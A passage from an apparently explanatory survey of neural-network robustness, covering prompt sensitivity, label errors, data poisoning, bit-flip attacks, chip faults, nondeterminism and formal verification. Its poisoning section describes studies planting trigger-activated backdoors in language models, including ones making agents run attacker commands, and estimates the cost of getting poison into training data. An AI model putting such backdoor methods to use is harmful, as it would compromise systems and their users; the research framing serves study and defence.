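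GSM-Symbolic, by Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024), turned GSM8K problems into templates with interchangeable names and numbers. Models' accuracy varied between versions of the same problem and fell when only the numbers changed. The researchers also added sentences that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer, which lowered accuracy by up to 65%. For instance, a problem about counting kiwis might mention that five were smaller than average, and models would subtract the five.

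In 2023 Sclar and colleagues varied the spacing, separators and capital letters in prompts, which changed the accuracy of one version of Llama 2 by up to 76 points. That was the gap between the best and worst formats they found, so a typical change of layout would have mattered much less.

Many of these older findings no longer describe current models. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated 50 published experiments on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to each effect and counted a finding as expired if at most a fifth of the original effect remained. Twenty-two findings had expired, 17 had weakened, eight had persisted and three had grown stronger. Five of the nine findings about reasoning had expired. Newer models mostly no longer fail at counting letters, doing arithmetic in unusual number bases or finding a fact in the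 middle of a long text. The analysis appeared as a blog post without peer review, as UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* points out. Because expiry is judged by the trend, a weakness can also count as expired when individual models still have it.

Rewording now seems to matter little for simple factual questions. Search Engine Journal's *Google: Subject/Object Entity Order Affects AI Answers* reports a study by Google researchers in which rewording a question had no significant effect on whether leading models recalled a fact, but reversing it made recall harder. A model trained on text saying that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club is less likely to answer correctly when the question names the club and asks for the band. It can still pick the right answer from a list, so it has learned the fact but cannot always retrieve it.

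Models also lose accuracy when a task is spread over several messages. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* describes a test by Philippe Laban and his team, who gave models the same information either in one message or in several. Splitting it lowered accuracy by 39% in older models and still by 33% in models from GPT-5 onward. Some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python programming tasks.

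Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 recent models on questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt. The same five passed an average of 85.8% of the groups when passing required consistent success across repeated attempts and all four variants. Questions about pictures accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with these than with text questions.

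Each group grew out of a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four attempts, so these figures are not error rates for ordinary easy questions. The stricter score also combines errors caused by a variant with errors that occur by chance when the question stays the same. Still, the best five models solved every group at least once, so they clearly have the ability they sometimes fail to use.

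Other experiments alter a model's written reasoning instead of the question. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, inserted faulty steps into reasoning that 13 models had to continue. Arithmetic errors reduced small models' accuracy by 50 to 60% but did far less harm to large ones. Unit-conversion errors still reduced medium-sized models' accuracy by more than 5%, while unnecessary steps barely reduced even the smallest models' accuracy. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) found that models trained to reason at length mostly withstand such changes, though changing the style of the reasoning can still affect them.

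### Gradual averages and sudden failures

Lohn based his doubt that networks are brittle on two sets of measurements. In the first, he tested five networks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures with ten kinds of damage, each at ten levels, that the networks had not been trained to handle. As blur increased, accuracy fell roughly in a straight line and then levelled off far above random guessing. Other kinds of damage made it fall faster or more suddenly. Many small blocks scattered over a picture did more harm than one large block that covered the same area. The networks had different weak points. Inception, for example, was comparatively stable under noise but did poorly when pictures became brighter or darker.

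Lohn did not test people on these pictures. To compare people with a machine, he used published results for Deep Speech 2, a speech-to-text system. The error rates below are the percentages of words that the system and people got wrong.

| Speech | Deep Speech 2 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Read aloud, easiest set | 3.10% | 5.03% |
| European accents | 18.44% | 12.76% |
| Indian accents | 22.89% | 22.15% |
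| Real background noise | 21.59% | 11.84% |
| Simulated background noise | 42.55% | 31.33% |

Lohn's claim that the system's decline is comparable to people's is fair for Indian accents but too favorable to the system for noise. The system's error rate was 18.5 points higher with real background noise than on the easiest set, while people's was 6.8 points higher. Lohn also notes that the system's training data may have included similar accents and noise, which may have given it an advantage.

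Averages like these can hide a large drop in accuracy on a small group of pictures. In *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022), researchers added random noise only to the part of a picture that contained a misleading background cue and left the object alone. On pictures of loggerhead turtles, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 96.9% to 23.1%, and CLIP's fell from 84.6% to 30.8%. The researchers chose this case as an illustration, and the percentages are consistent with a set of only 65 pictures, so it does not represent the typical class. But ImageNet's test set has 1,000 classes of equal size, so a fall of 74 points in one class lowers the overall average by only 0.07 points.

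*Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024) found a similar drop in accuracy when CLIP was used to distinguish crabs from spiders. CLIP correctly identified only about 42% of spiders pictured on a beach, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

A network's label for a single picture changes abruptly, though its confidence may fall gradually first and give some warning. But a network that follows a shortcut can be confident and wrong. Whether a system fails gradually or sharply therefore depends on what its user needs. A company that sorts millions of holiday photographs can work with a slowly falling average, but someone who needs to recognise turtles has to test on turtles. Changing to another network may not help much, because *Spuriosity Rankings* found that models tend to depend heavily on shortcuts in the same classes, with an average correlation of 0.69.

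## Experiments with errors in data, weights and arithmetic

Errors inside a system can also make it fail, even when its inputs are ordinary. A worker may have mislabelled a training picture, a memory chip may hold a wrong weight, or a processor may get a multiplication wrong. In experiments, networks usually tolerate a lot of random damage but very little deliberate damage. As with changes to inputs, random errors largely cancel out, while deliberate ones can add up or hit the few places that matter most. Some faults fall in between because nobody chose them but they repeat in the same direction.

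### Wrong labels in test sets

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for label errors in ten widely used test sets of pictures, text and sound. A program flagged items for which a trained model strongly preferred a different label. Five online workers then checked each flagged item, except in the two largest sets, where they checked a random sample of the flagged items. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels in a set were wrong. The share was 0.15% in MNIST, 5.8% in ImageNet and about 10% in QuickDraw, a collection of quick sketches.

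These figures are lower limits, because the workers saw only flagged items. Experts who checked 1,000 unflagged ImageNet pictures found problems with 16% of the labels, which suggests a total closer to 20%. But only 3.2% of these pictures clearly belonged to the other class that the program suggested, and another 9.1% fitted both labels.

Correcting the label errors hardly changed the ranking of 34 ImageNet networks, but the ranking changed drastically when Northcutt and colleagues looked only at the mislabelled pictures with a clear correction. On those pictures, NASNet, a large network, came first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 went from last to first. The large networks had apparently learned to reproduce the labellers' typical mistakes. These mistakes are mostly systematic; for example, a labeller is more likely to call a tiger a cheetah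 than a CD player.

To see when this would affect a whole test set, the researchers removed correctly labelled pictures at random. ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 once the share of originally mislabelled pictures rose from 2.9% to 9%. The selection of these pictures may exaggerate the reversal, because a picture was included only if workers confirmed the label that ResNet-50 had suggested, which favours networks that resemble ResNet-50. Still, a company's own data probably contain more label errors than these well-known collections, and a developer who never corrects them can't tell whether the ranking is right.

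### Training on mostly wrong labels

Random errors in training labels do surprisingly little harm. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) kept a set of correctly labelled pictures and added randomly labelled ones. With 100 random labels for every correct one, a convolutional network still recognised 91% of MNIST digits. At ten to one, a deeper network classified 85% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. At five to one, a network's five highest-ranked classes included the right one for 70% of ImageNet pictures.

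Counting the labels shows why this is possible. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 similar pictures of the digit 3, each with one correct label and 100 random ones. The label 3 then appears about 11,000 times, 1,000 times as the correct label and about 10,000 times by chance. Each of the other nine digits appears about 10,000 times. Chance typically shifts such a count by only about 100, so 3 is clearly the most common label, and a network that learns the most common label will classify these pictures correctly.

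An attacker who could choose the wrong labels would label every added 3 as an 8. Slightly more than one wrong label for each correct one would then make 8 the most common label for 3s, whereas 100 random labels for each correct one would not. Rolnick and colleagues tested a milder version of this attack by concentrating the wrong labels on particular classes. Accuracy stayed about the same until the most frequent wrong label was nearly as common as the right one.

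The result depends on having enough correct labels. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, a network needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were fifty. The researchers also tried four learning rates at each noise level and kept the best, which tended to be lower when there was more noise. They assumed that the errors came from a random process, not an adversary.

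Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) prove in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* that, with K classes and errors spread evenly among them, certain networks approach the best possible accuracy as the data grow without limit, provided that the probability of a wrong label is below (K − 1)/K. For ten digits, this limit is 90%, just above the 89% of labels that were wrong in Rolnick's hardest MNIST experiment. At the limit, every label is equally likely whatever the picture shows, so the labels carry no information.

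Random damage to text may be less harmless. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on text with a known share corrupted and measured how much worse they predicted clean text. Under smooth mathematical conditions, the loss in quality grows with the square of the corrupted share, so a tenth of the corruption does a hundredth of the damage. The measured exponent was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training time. In one simplified model they solve exactly, the exponent can be 1/2, so a tenth of the corruption still does almost a third of the damage.

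### Planted examples

Data poisoning means planting examples in the training data to change what a model learns. The attacker often wants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) reported the largest poisoning experiment until then, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training text to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Planting 250 documents worked at every model size, but planting 100 did not work at any. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

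The attack's success depended on the number of planted documents, not their share of the data, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The share was decisive in the label experiments, probably because right labels contradict wrong ones for the same pictures, whereas ordinary text doesn't contain the trigger and so never contradicts the planted documents. The share also made little difference in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. When Souly and colleagues increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the attack's success rate hardly changed.

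Diluting poisoned data with clean data can help an attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), a model fine-tuned only on poisoned examples showed the planted trait, answering in German, at most 2% of the time. Adding clean number sequences could make the trait stronger, but adding ordinary instructions and answers instead left the rate at 0%. Training on mostly poisoned examples was nearly unstable in these runs, which may explain part of the effect.

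Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives realistic post-training, the later stages in which developers turn a model into an assistant. Anthropic writes in its account of the study that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours, and that the main obstacle for attackers is getting their text into the training data at all.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor planted in pretraining data survived clean post-training. The planted text was meant to make an agent run an attacker's command when it met a trigger. An attack counted as successful if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. With the more effective of two triggers, the attack succeeded on 13.1% of test prompts in a model with 0.6 billion weights, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. The poisoned models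 did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so those tests would not have revealed the backdoor.

These rates required planted text amounting to 0.1% of 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), about 240 times as much as Souly's 250 documents. Hu and colleagues still saw some success in their largest model at 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, close to Souly's amount.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found the opposite effect of size. They planted text that favoured one brand over its competitor, at up to 0.1% of the training tokens. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, this raised the preference by 19 percentage points before post-training but only 2.6 after it. In their smallest model, the increase fell from 18.6 points to 7.4. Post-training on ordinary conversations may weaken a general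 preference while leaving a backdoor intact, because the conversations rarely contain its trigger. The two studies also measured success differently, and a single success in 32 attempts is much easier to achieve than a shift in the average.

Graf and colleagues also estimated how much text planted in public comments would reach a training set. About 3.4% of the web pages they examined had comments, 71.9% of simulated comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those passed the filters. Multiplying these shares gives 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted 250 documents in the data would have to try about 190,000 pages. The estimate is based on simulations and one publicly available filtering process, and other developers may filter differently. Some sources are easier to reach. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, cites an estimate that someone could poison 0.01% of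 LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned web pictures, for around $60.

### Data faults that grow

Data faults can do lasting harm without an attacker. In *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, East and West Africa and the United States working in high-stakes fields such as health and conservation. They describe "data cascades", in which a problem with the data sets off a chain of problems later in a project. Suppose staff at one clinic enter zero whenever they have no measurement. A model might learn that zeros are normal, its developers might tune it to fit them, and the error might go unnoticed until the model misjudges patients elsewhere.

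Such an error is undirected, but the same person or instrument repeats it, so it doesn't cancel out as Rolnick's random labels do. The interviews show how these problems develop and why practitioners miss them. Sambasivan and colleagues found that people who build AI systems value data work least, although its quality matters most in these fields. Interviews cannot measure how much a given data fault lowers accuracy, which would take an experiment with and without the fault.

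### Removing weights and flipping bits

Developers routinely remove detail from trained networks to make them smaller and faster. Pruning deletes the weights that seem to matter least. In 2015 Song Han and colleagues cut AlexNet from 61 million weights to 6.7 million and, after retraining the remaining weights, lost no accuracy. Low-precision storage keeps all the weights but uses fewer bits for each.

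In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) tested a ResNet-18 network stored in 93 million bits, with eight bits per weight instead of the usual 32. It classified 69.8% of ImageNet pictures correctly, about the same as with 32 bits. Flipping 100 random bits lowered its accuracy by less than 1%, but flipping 13 chosen bits lowered it to 0.1%, the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes. They found those 13 bits by using the gradient to rank candidates and searching for the most damaging flips one after another.

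How much a bit flip changes a weight depends on the bit's position and the number format. In a common eight-bit format, flipping the lowest bit of the number 3 gives 2, but flipping the highest gives −125. In the standard 32-bit format, flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. If 100 random flips hit a network stored in this format, there is about a 96% chance that at least one would land on such a bit, and a single weight of that size could easily ruin the output. The finding that 100 random flips do little harm may therefore apply only to formats that limit how large a weight can become.

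The attacker in this experiment knows the network's weights and can change the memory of the machine that runs it, for example with Rowhammer, which disturbs memory cells by repeatedly accessing their neighbours. *BDFA* (Ghavami, Sadati and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that needs no training or test data, yet still reduced the accuracy of ResNet-50 from 75.96% to 13.94% with four bit flips. *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits* (2022) describes flips that change the answer for chosen inputs and leave most others alone, but it also assumes full knowledge of the network. An attacker with this much access may find it easier to replace the whole model. The attack is most plausible when the attacker shares a machine with the victim and has no other way to alter the model.

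A large language model can depend on a single weight. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024), Mengxia Yu and colleagues deleted one of a model's seven billion weights, and the model could no longer produce meaningful text. Deleting 7,000 other unusually large weights, some of them larger than that one, lowered its accuracy by at most a few percentage points. A random fault in a single weight would have only a one in seven billion chance of hitting the critical one.

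A model can depend on such a weight even if the weight stores little of what the model has learned. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) reports failed attempts to adapt models by training only their 100 to 8,192 most influential weights.

### Chips that miscalculate without warning

Silent data corruption occurs when a chip produces a wrong result without reporting an error. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) lists radiation, ageing parts and manufacturing defects among the causes, and describes these errors as fairly rare but potentially very damaging. In *Cores that don't count* (2021), Peter Hochschild and colleagues at Google reported a few faulty processor cores per several thousand machines. They counted ordinary processors, and the rate for AI chips may differ.

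Even a low defect rate matters in a large training run. If each of 20,000 chips has a 1 in 10,000 chance of developing such a defect during the run, the chance that at least one will is about 86%. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), the largest runs use tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months.

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) found that faulty chips rarely produced wrong values, but some were wrong by large factors. Gradient descent can often recover from a single bad step, because the following steps reduce the loss again. But a permanently defective chip can keep making similar errors, which may repeatedly push the weights in the same direction.

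The initial effect of a fault on training is a poor guide to its lasting damage. *TrainSDC* (2026) compared the largest change in the loss after a fault with the change that remained at the end of training. Faults in the computations that determine which earlier words a model takes into account did more lasting damage than faults in several other computations, which caused larger jumps in the loss that faded sooner. A developer who watches only for sudden jumps could miss the most damaging faults. The protective method in *TrainSDC* kept training stable even when faults were frequent enough that it would otherwise have failed.

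### Different answers to the same prompt

A language model set to temperature zero often gives different answers to the same prompt, even when no part is defective. The model assigns a score to each possible next token and, at this setting, always picks the token with the highest score, so the answers should be identical.

The cause is rounding. Many models use a 16-bit number format called BF16, which keeps only eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512, it can represent only even whole numbers, and a result exactly halfway between two of them goes to the one whose last binary digit is zero. The sum of 256, 1 and 1 therefore depends on how the computer groups the additions:

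(256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258

On the first line, 256 + 1 should be 257, but the computer rounds it down to 256, and then does so again. The same thing happens with 32-bit numbers, but only from 16,777,216 upwards, so the errors are much smaller relative to the result.

A company that runs a model for many users processes their requests in batches. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the chips split long sums differently depending on the batch size, which changes the order of the additions. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at the time.

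Most of these differences have no effect, because the same token still scores highest. But for scores near 12, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 0.0625 apart. If two tokens' scores differ by that amount, their probabilities differ by only about 6%, and rounding can change which token ranks first. Once the model picks a different token, the rest of its answer can diverge completely, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes.

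*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared language models' answers across 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. Always picking the most probable token did not guarantee identical answers, and accuracy varied more for models that reason at length. Longer answers give rounding more chances to change a token. If each token had a 0.1% chance of changing, an answer of 100 tokens would change about 10% of the time, and one of 5,000 tokens more than 99% of the time. With 32-bit numbers, the top token's probability hardly varied between settings, but they take twice as much memory as 16-bit numbers.

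This fault requires no attacker and no defect, so it is probably the most common one in this section. It is usually mild, because the model scores both tokens almost equally, but one of them may be the wrong digit in a calculation. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that developers often rely on repeatable answers when they compare models or check whether an update has broken something. If a score changes by a point between two versions of a model, they need to repeat the test with different batch sizes before they attribute the change to the update.

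## Mathematical proofs about trained networks

After an attack fails, a harmful change to the input may still exist. A proof can rule this out for every input in a stated set, so it also holds against attacks that researchers have yet to invent, as long as they use only inputs in that set.

Researchers most often try to prove that a network's answer stays the same for every input within a distance ε of a given input.

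A program that searches for such proofs, called a verifier, may find a proof, find a counterexample, or stop without finding either. A verifier is sound if it never reports a proof of a false claim, and complete if it always finds either a proof or a counterexample when given enough time.

Suppose attacks change the answers for 250 of 1,000 test pictures, and a verifier proves that the answers for 600 others are correct and cannot change. Certified accuracy is 60%. The remaining 150 pictures are undecided, so the true robust accuracy lies between 60% and 75%.

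### Why an exact answer can take so long

In many networks, each unit replaces a negative sum z with zero, a rule written relu(z), so the unit is either on or off. If the state of every unit were known, the network would be linear and the question easy to answer. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 10⁹⁰.

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) credits Katz and colleagues with proving in 2017 that the verification problem is NP-complete. The proof translates a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a question about a network. The puzzle is to determine whether any choice of true and false meets every condition in a list, with conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true".

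With 1 for true and 0 for false, relu(B − A − C) is 1 when that condition fails and 0 otherwise. A network can add up one such unit for each condition. To rule out inputs between 0 and 1, it also adds relu(A) − relu(2A − 1) for each variable, which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. The network's output can then reach zero only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which nobody knows how to do. Checking a proposed counterexample is easy, but every known complete method takes exponentially long in the worst case.

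### Interval bounds by hand

Trained networks are often easier than the worst case. A simple method follows the range of possible values through the network. Take a network with two inputs and two switching units, which answers "yes" if its output is positive:

f(x₁, x₂) = relu(x₁ − x₂) − relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 0.1

At the point (0.6, 0.2), the output is 0.4 − 0 + 0.1 = 0.5. The table shows the ranges when each input may change by up to 0.1 or up to 0.25.

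| Quantity | Changes up to 0.1 | Changes up to 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.35 to 0.85 |
| x₂ | 0.1 to 0.3 | −0.05 to 0.45 |
| x₁ − x₂ | 0.2 to 0.6 | −0.1 to 0.9 |
| relu(x₁ − x₂) | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.9 |
| x₁ + x₂ − 1 | −0.4 to 0 | −0.7 to 0.3 |
| relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | 0 | 0 to 0.3 |
| Output | 0.3 to 0.7 | −0.2 to 1.0 |

With changes up to 0.1, the output is at least 0.3, so the answer is always "yes". This proof is complete and takes little more work than running the network twice.

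With changes up to 0.25, the lower bound is −0.2, which proves nothing, although the true minimum is 0.1. The bound is too low because the interval method calculates each unit's range separately, even though both units depend on the same inputs. The output could reach −0.2 only if the first unit output 0 while the second output 0.3. But the second outputs 0.3 only when x₁ = 0.85 and x₂ = 0.45, and the first then outputs 0.4.

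This slack grows quickly with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used intervals instead of more precise bounds in parts of several digit classifiers. The final bounds hardly changed in a network with two layers of 256 units, but moved by more than 700 in one with six layers.

### Linear bounds and splitting

Linear relaxation keeps each bound as a formula in the original inputs, so that terms can cancel. If z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, two straight lines enclose relu(z):

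a · z ≤ relu(z) ≤ u · (z − l) / (u − l)

The slope a can be any number from 0 to 1. In the example, x₁ + x₂ − 1 lies between −0.7 and 0.3, so its unit outputs at most 0.3 · (x₁ + x₂ − 0.3). This gives

f ≥ a · (x₁ − x₂) − 0.3 · (x₁ + x₂ − 0.3) + 0.1

With a = 0, the lowest value is −0.2 again. With a = 0.3, x₁ cancels and the bound becomes 0.19 − 0.6x₂, which is at least −0.08, the best result any slope gives. Modern verifiers use gradients to search for good slopes, much as training uses them to search for good weights.

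A bound of −0.08 still proves nothing, so the verifier splits the problem according to the sign of x₁ + x₂ − 1:

- If it is zero or negative, its unit outputs 0. The output is relu(x₁ − x₂) + 0.1, which is at least 0.1.
- If it is positive, its unit outputs exactly x₁ + x₂ − 1. Since relu(x₁ − x₂) is at least x₁ − x₂, the output is at least (x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 0.1 = 1.1 − 2x₂, and therefore at least 0.2.

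Every permitted input falls under one of these cases, so the answer is always "yes". Intervals alone would still have given −0.2 in the case where the sum is positive.

Branch-and-bound repeats this procedure. The verifier computes linear bounds, splits on an undecided unit if they are too loose, and drops each branch once its bound is good enough. Twenty rounds of splitting can produce a million branches, so success depends on dropping most of them early. Graphics processors can handle thousands of branches at once, but memory limits the size of the network. In an example by Vorobyov and Ilyushin, the weights of a single very wide layer take up about 4 gigabytes before the verifier stores any bounds.

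### The 2026 competition

Since 2020, developers of verifiers have compared their tools in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The final ranking in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) had seven. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the organisers run all the tools on rented computers of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and none for giving up, and it loses 150 for a wrong result.

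α,β-CROWN won, as it had in 2025. It combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems (94%) in the main part of the competition, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its two developers built in two months with Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, came second with 3,108. A deliberately simple tool that tried a standard attack and then linear bounds without splitting solved 1,551 (46%).

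People chose the problems with the tools in mind, so the 94% does not show that verifiers can settle 94% of questions about networks in general. The results also varied widely between groups of problems. Four tools solved all 100 networks built from logic puzzles like the one above. For three traffic-sign classifiers, α,β-CROWN solved 36 of 45 problems, all by finding counterexamples, and no tool proved any property.

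The largest network was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. The winner proved all 18 properties set for it. Some of these properties allowed changes to a single pixel, and others allowed changes to all 150,528 input values. The number of weights is a poor measure of difficulty, because a unit whose state is the same for every permitted input does not have to be split into separate cases.

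Transformers are harder to verify because they use more kinds of nonlinear operation. The competition's two image transformers had only 68,000 to 76,000 weights and classified about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 properties for changes of up to 1/255. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but the people who proposed these problems had removed nearly all pictures with known counterexamples, so a false proof would probably have gone unnoticed. ACT received penalties for ten results elsewhere in the competition.

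Eight of the 13 tools received at least one penalty for an incorrect result or a missing counterexample. The winning tool received one penalty, in a group of problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Verifiers are complicated programs, and a bug in one can produce a false proof. In the long term, the organisers want tools to write out their proofs so that a separate program can check them.

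### Proofs about exact numbers, programs that round

Most verifiers analyze a network as if it computed with exact numbers, but the network in use rounds its results. Suppose a verifier proves that an output is always at least 0.00001. If rounding errors can total 0.00002, the running program may still return a negative number. Its result can also change with the chip or the order of the additions, as it does in language models. A proof with a wide margin still holds despite such errors, and some tools include rounding in their calculations, as PyRAT does on ordinary processors.

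In earlier competitions, the organisers accepted counterexamples whose inputs fell slightly outside the stated limits. One tool could prove a property while another refuted it with an input just outside the permitted set, and both would count as right. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must meet the limits exactly. The organisers run that input through one fixed version of standard software. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result does not count against tools that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that no rule of this kind can settle cases very close to the boundary for every machine.

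### Verifying language models

The open language model Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion weights, more than 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and 13 million times as many as the competition's largest image transformer.

Text also makes it harder to define the set of inputs. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) shows that a verifier with access only to a model's answers must, in the worst case, test every possible text up to the chosen length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. Proofs therefore need a set of inputs with a structure that the verifier can use, such as all texts that follow a given pattern.

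The competition's language problems avoid most of this difficulty. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the verifier examines only a small classifier, with about 4,000 weights, that takes this list as input. The set to verify is a box that encloses the lists for several rewordings of a sentence. The best tools solved all 1,080 problems, 662 of them by finding counterexamples. But a point in the box may not correspond to any real sentence, so a counterexample may be one that no user could type. The proofs also do not cover rewordings whose lists fall outside the box.

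In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) applied verifiers to parts of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to check the simplified networks that researchers use to interpret a model's internal values. Existing verifiers could not handle the full model, so they examined one layer at a time. At one layer, they could prove that only two or three of the 20 most active features would stay active when words were replaced with synonyms. This result was partly due to GPT-2 itself, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed its predicted next token in 21% of cases.

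Developers could also limit a network's steepness, so that small changes to the input can never have large effects. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* argues that this approach works poorly for language models. The limits for each layer multiply, so if each of 24 layers can at most double a change, the combined limit is about 17 million times the original change. Tighter limits would keep a model from switching its attention sharply from one word to another, which it needs to do to follow exact rules.

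### A vote over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter put into its standard form in 2019, works for networks of any size because it uses only their answers. A program makes many copies of a picture, adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every value, and runs the network on each copy. The most common answer becomes the system's answer. If the network gives this answer with probability p, and p is above one half, then no change with an L2 size below

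R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result of the vote. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a normal variable falls with probability p. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, it is about 2.33, so R is about 1.16.

Changing the picture shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. The attacker's best case is that all copies with the winning answer lie on one side of a flat boundary and the change moves the cloud straight towards it. When 99% of the copies get the winning answer (p = 0.99), this boundary is 2.33σ from the centre of the cloud, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and the winning answer keeps its majority until the centre reaches the boundary. The same geometry places errors close to typical noisy pictures, so a small change to one of them can make the original network err, even though the vote is protected.

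The guarantee depends on the norm. Changing each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 gives a change with an L2 size of √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. A radius of 1.16 does not cover this. If an attacker changes every value equally, that radius covers only about 5/255 per value. For a radius of 1.74 with σ = 0.5, the network would have to give the same answer for about 99.975% of the noisy copies. More noise would extend the radius for a given p but also hide more of the picture.

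Nobody can compute p exactly, so the program estimates it from a sample. If the network gives the same answer for all 1,000 copies, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and R is about 1.23. A radius of 1.74 requires the same answer for more than 27,000 copies. The guarantee is therefore statistical, with a small chance of error, and certifying one picture can require running the network tens of thousands of times.

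In 2022 Carlini and colleagues used an image generator to remove the noise from each copy before classifying it. They certified 71% accuracy on ImageNet for changes with an L2 size of up to 0.5. A change of 0.5 spread evenly over an image's 150,528 values alters each value by about a third of one brightness step, but an attacker could also concentrate it on a few pixels.

### How much accuracy researchers can prove

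When the limits apply to each pixel value, researchers get the best results by training networks to be easy to verify, because ordinary training leaves too many units undecided. Developers usually add interval bounds to training and lower both the loss under an attack and the highest loss that the bounds allow. Kaulen used such a method to train six networks, which Ladner and colleagues describe as state of the art. The verifier α,β-CROWN then ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test pictures per network.

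| Task and permitted change | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, up to 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, up to 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, up to 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, up to 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, up to 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
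| TinyImageNet, up to 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

TinyImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes. The undecided pictures alone, 2,994 out of 60,000, took about 35 days of computing time.

At 8/255, the highest known accuracy under attack is 75.28%, while the highest certified accuracy in this table is 35.49%. Faster verifiers would not close this gap, because certified accuracy would rise only to 36.83% even if all the undecided pictures turned out to be robust. The larger problem is that training a network so that its robustness can be proved makes it less accurate, and these networks misclassify more than 40% of unaltered pictures.

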